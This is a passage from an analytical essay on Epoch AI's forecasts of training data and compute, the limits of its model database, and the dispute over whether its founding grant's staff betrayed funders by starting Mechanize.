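- scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words each
- public computer code: the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words

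These sources made up 30% to 50% of the text in existing high-quality datasets. Scaling up from that share gave a total of 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17 trillion), only about four and a half times the largest dataset at the time.

| Stock | Year of exhaustion, historical trend (90% interval) | Year of exhaustion, compute projection (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6–2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
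| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |

A rough calculation gives a slightly later date for high-quality text. At one doubling every 15.8 months, 2 trillion words would grow to 9 trillion in just under three years, around August 2025. That date is within the study's interval, near its late end.

The intervals are narrow because they cover uncertainty about the sizes and growth rates but not the possibility that developers would change their methods. Villalobos and colleagues listed several such changes, including synthetic data, better ways of extracting good text from poor sources, and models that learn more from the same text. They wrote that they had "significant reasons" to think their own models missed part of how machine learning would evolve.

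A 2024 revision of the study gave a single window for all public human text, projecting that models would use the full supply between 2026 and 2032. Heavy overtraining, which means training a model on more data than is ideal for its size, would make this happen one or two years sooner. Private messages and closed social media might triple the stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but demand was growing so fast that this would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. Using such text would also seriously violate people's privacy.

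The conclusion changed more than the dates did. In 2022 the researchers thought a shortage of data might slow AI progress, but they later thought it likely that developers would overcome it with synthetic data, transfer from other kinds of data and more efficient training. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard has no newer date, so 2026 to 2032 remains the range to use, and that period has only just begun. The dates projected in 2022 for running out of high-quality text have passed. Frontier training compute kept growing at about 5× a year, so if high-quality text did run short, it did not stop developers from scaling up.

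### What the database leaves out

All three studies depend on which models Epoch counts, and its list has never been complete. The 2022 compute study favoured systems with papers in English. Sevilla and colleagues used subjective judgement to select models from 2020 onwards, because recent papers had not had time to collect citations. They argued that adding obscure papers evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But they conceded that obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, so a larger sample would probably show slightly slower growth before 2010 and faster growth since.

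The criteria have since widened. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, a model can now also qualify by having over a million monthly users or by costing over a million dollars to train. The cost criterion could make the trend look steeper, because expensive models use a lot of compute and are mostly recent. Epoch's frontier measure largely avoids this problem because it ranks models by compute alone. In a later analysis of why frontier compute grows, Epoch got much the same results when it counted the top 5, 10 or 15 models and when it varied the starting year from 2017 to 2019.

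Ranking models by compute still requires compute figures, and the leading companies now publish few of them. The successful "prediction" of GPT-4's training compute from GPT-3's, for instance, compares an extrapolation with Epoch's own estimate, because there was no official figure. In September 2026 the largest training run Epoch could identify was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a growth rate of 5× a year, some developer has probably gone well beyond that without disclosing it.

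Epoch has responded by recording how confident it is in its estimates, publishing the data so that others can correct it, and asking developers for more. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which introduces an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, urged researchers to report their compute use consistently. It argued that this would improve forecasts, make it clearer how much progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms, and give regulators something tangible to base rules on.

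## The dispute over what the money was for

The dispute broke out in April 2025, when several of Epoch's staff left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. But a reader called ofer had raised the underlying worry, that research on AI progress can speed up that progress, in June 2022, two days after Epoch introduced itself online. In *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) had pointed readers to press coverage of their study of training compute, and ofer noticed that *The Economist* had presented the work under the title "The blessings of scale". ofer wrote that research like Epoch's could do a lot of good but could backfire if it got many people excited about building larger models, and asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to present it.

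Sevilla replied that any staff member could object before publication. The group would then discuss the objection, hold the work back if the harm outweighed the benefits, and consult trusted partners if it couldn't agree. When another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this happened, Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions, none of which led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as concern about drawing attention to a topic.

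He also thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters, and would benefit from the best guesses of those who studied them most. He argued that talk about scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more, because they already had "huge incentives". He accepted that Epoch still had to consider how its work might do harm.

### Public evidence for people who disagree

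Sevilla sees Epoch's job as producing evidence that anyone can use, and by that standard the grant did well. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both applied stricter rules to models above a threshold of training compute. Heim told Henshall that Epoch's database had been invaluable to policymakers working on such measures, and that no other database was as "exhaustive and rigorous".

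A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models will cross it, and when. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the first model will cross a threshold set at ten times today's largest run in about 17 months. A regulator who assumed that compute only doubled each year would expect this to take more than three years.

Heim co-founded Epoch and was still affiliated with it, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Dutch government also cited Epoch's work in its policy paper on generative AI, as did a report on the safety of advanced AI commissioned by the British government. These citations show that the work reached governments, but not that it changed a rule. Only part of the credit belongs to the founding grant, because volunteers had built the first database before the grant arrived.

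Sevilla also wrote in 2025 that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on the race to superintelligence, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he shared neither outlook. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donors and clients as varied as the EU AI Office, the British government, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 towards a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that he wouldn't agree with every decision the work informed, but that people who know more about AI make better decisions on average.

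That average might not reassure a funder worried about catastrophe. A regulator can use a growth rate to set a threshold, but an investor can use the same rate to decide to finance a larger data centre. Whether public evidence reduces risk depends on who acts on it, which Epoch doesn't control.

### Apollo Research and Mechanize

Two of Epoch's founders used what they had learned for opposite purposes. Marius Hobbhahn left to create Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose work includes studying whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize in mid-April 2025.

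Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. Its stated goal was "the full automation of the economy" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, *Fortune*). The company measured its potential market by the wages of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett joined Besiroglu from Epoch. Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay there for about another month. Sevilla later said that a fourth person had also moved from Epoch to Mechanize.

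Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that the company was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI and called him "a traitor". Another X user thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work.

Sevilla answered that Epoch was not a company incubator and that its staff would naturally sometimes leave to act on their own beliefs. He wrote that if they wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, it might negotiate a fair price. He did not say whether Mechanize had made such a deal. He gave Apollo Research and Mechanize as examples of the range of opinion among his staff. But a funder of work on AI risk has reason to treat the two differently, because Apollo Research does the kind of work such a funder pays for, while Mechanize might make AI risk more urgent.

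### Barnett's defence and the replies

The accusation became narrower as people argued about it. One critic first wrote that Epoch's staff had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down. Another commenter objected that this might never have been Open Philanthropy's aim. The critic then changed the accusation to say that the funders wanted to understand trends in AI capabilities to make AI safer, and that former staff were using the results to speed AI up.

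Barnett denied both versions. He wrote that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI and redirected it. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him as an employee contained no stipulation about slowing AI. Even if it had, he thought it would be absurd for a past funder's views to bind him permanently.

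He also thought it was right to speed AI up. He argued that faster development would bring large medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, and would not predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash found his defence unpersuasive but asked readers not to vote it down, because it deserved a hearing.

Several people replied that an obligation doesn't have to be written down. One imagined a lawyer who spends years at an environmental group, gains skills and a reputation at its expense, and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. The lawyer may not have broken a contract, but the group could fairly feel betrayed. The obligation could also be temporary, like the limits governments often place on what officials may do for a time after they leave. The same commenter said they would probably acquit Barnett, and were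 objecting only to the idea that it would take an explicit clause to bind him.

In a related reply, one commenter argued that an organisation may owe the unspent part of a multi-year grant to the donor, or to another group with the original aim, if its leaders change their minds and the donor would not have funded the later years knowing this. For example, a progressive campaign that turned moderate shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new cause. The commenter thought the argument applied less strongly to Epoch, because its change was smaller and its donors had arguably received the forecasting they paid for.

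Others worried about trust. Forecasters need staff with varied opinions and safety researchers who will talk to them freely. Both are harder to find if people expect a colleague to use what they say to build a company they consider dangerous. But a general rule against using knowledge in ways its source dislikes would be hard to accept, because it would also condemn people who left OpenAI over safety and then used what they had learned there to criticise it. An Epoch employee added that the safety community would create an intellectual bubble if it took its forecasts only from committed safety advocates.

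The public evidence supports Barnett on explicit promises, but his critics are right that promises can also be implicit. To show that Epoch broke an implicit promise, they would need evidence of what Open Philanthropy and Epoch understood in 2022.

### What each side understood in 2022

Open Philanthropy hasn't published the grant agreement, so readers can't use it to check Barnett's defence, which he qualified with "as far as I know". He was speaking as a former employee about the grant that had paid him, which may not have been the June 2022 grant.

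Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its programme on AI risk, which supports the critics on one point, since it evidently expected the work to help with those risks. That doesn't mean Epoch had agreed to oppose faster AI. A funder can pay for neutral research because it thinks people who share its aims will use it well.

The launch announcement fits that reading. Sevilla and colleagues meant their forecasts to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. They planned some work on AI governance where they were well placed to do it, but they didn't promise to slow AI down.

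Other early evidence also suggests that Epoch was concerned with safety. It vetted its own publications for harm, which a purely statistical organisation would have little reason to do. In early 2023 Epoch AI said that it wanted to "enable better governance" of the transition to advanced AI and to study "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". Heim worked at a governance research centre when the group formed, and Hobbhahn later founded a safety organisation. A donor in 2022 could reasonably have seen Epoch as a close ally of the safety movement.

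By June 2025 Epoch called itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would be good for society. It would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. It also now invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its research matters most. Epoch described its aims in different terms in 2022, so the 2025 statement should not be taken as its position at that time.

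Sevilla wrote in April 2025 that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall at 15%. He worried more about concentrated power and people gradually losing control over their affairs than about a violent takeover. On balance he favoured faster development, partly because his older relatives could lose a great deal from an extra ten years' wait. He stressed that these were his personal views and that his colleagues' views varied.

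If this account is right, it counts against the suggestion that the founders misrepresented themselves to get the money. But it describes only one founder, and what Besiroglu, who led Mechanize, believed in June 2022 is not on record. The change of mind also strengthens the argument about unspent funds, which depends only on Epoch's leaders having changed their minds while they still had a donor's money.

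### Whose money paid for the work of 2025

Very little of the first grant, and probably none, can have been left when Mechanize launched. The grant was likely meant to last until about September 2023. Even if Epoch had saved all $1.96 million until that October and then spent it before any other money, its planned budget of $2.64 million for the following year would have used it up by the end of June 2024, more than nine months before the launch.

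Any claim for the return of unspent money would have to concern the April 2023 grant or a later one. Epoch had asked for $6.07 million to cover October 2023 to September 2025, and Open Philanthropy gave it $6,922,565, about $850,000 more. On the planned budget, this grant alone could have paid for Epoch's work beyond the month in which its staff announced Mechanize.

The founding grant may still have helped Mechanize indirectly. It turned Epoch from a volunteer project into a workplace where Besiroglu could build his reputation, and Epoch later employed the people who joined him at Mechanize. The grant gave Hobbhahn a similar start. Most research grants have such effects, and funders can't easily prevent this unless they support only people who already agree with them.

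### Whether the research sped up AI

Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, including its research on scaling laws, its studies of what limits scaling, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

The 2022 studies are less likely to have sped up AI development. They mostly recorded what developers had already done, and the leading companies knew their own training runs far better than Epoch did, so Sevilla's point about incentives seems right for them. It applies less well to investors, governments and smaller developers, which had less information of their own and might have learned from Epoch how much the leaders were gaining from scale.

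The later growth figures show no obvious effect. Epoch's 2025 estimate of growth in training compute was almost the same as its 2022 estimate for regular-scale models. The groups of models differ and the periods overlap, so the comparison would miss a small acceleration, but it is evidence against a large one.

The critics have a better case with FrontierMath. Developers can use a benchmark to find where their models fail, then train models to do better on it. As of June 2025, OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, which Sevilla called a mistake. But Epoch developed the benchmark in 2024 and 2025, after the founding grant had probably run out. Critics who cite FrontierMath are objecting to Epoch's later work, which the 2022 grant contributed to only by helping Epoch survive long enough to do it.

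### What the later grants reveal

One critic predicted that Mechanize would make it harder for Epoch to raise money. Its largest funder has since given it more than ever.

| General-support grant | Amount | Timing relative to Mechanize's launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | Before |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | Before |
| April 2024 or February 2025 | $4,132,488 | Before |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | Same month |
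| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | After |

Epoch dates the middle grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures dates it to February 2025 and says that it covers two years. Epoch may be giving the date of the decision and Good Ventures the date of a later formal step, which would also explain the conflicting dates for the large MIT grant. Both dates are before Mechanize's launch, so the grant is not evidence of how the funder reacted to the launch.

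The April 2025 grant isn't much better evidence, because staff usually investigate a grant for some time before awarding it, and Open Philanthropy may have settled this one before Besiroglu's announcement. The October 2026 grant is clearer evidence. Coefficient Giving made it eighteen months after the launch, when Epoch's neutrality was published on its website, and it was more than eleven times the size of the first. Earlier that year, Coefficient Giving had also given $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. It evidently didn't regard the episode as a reason to stop supporting Epoch, whatever it thought of Mechanize.

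The renewals are weak evidence that the founding grant achieved its purpose. The first came in April 2023, only ten months after the founding grant, when Epoch's best-known paper was still one it had published before receiving any of the money. The later grants paid for a much larger organisation that ran benchmarks and tracked data centres, after AI had become far more important to governments and investors. A funder might want that work in 2026 even if the 2022 forecasts had never improved any of its decisions. It might also renew because it knows the staff well or because few other groups do the same work.

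A funder is also not an impartial judge of its own earlier choice. Coefficient Giving could settle much of the dispute by naming decisions that Epoch's early research changed, but it has published no such assessment of the 2022 grant.
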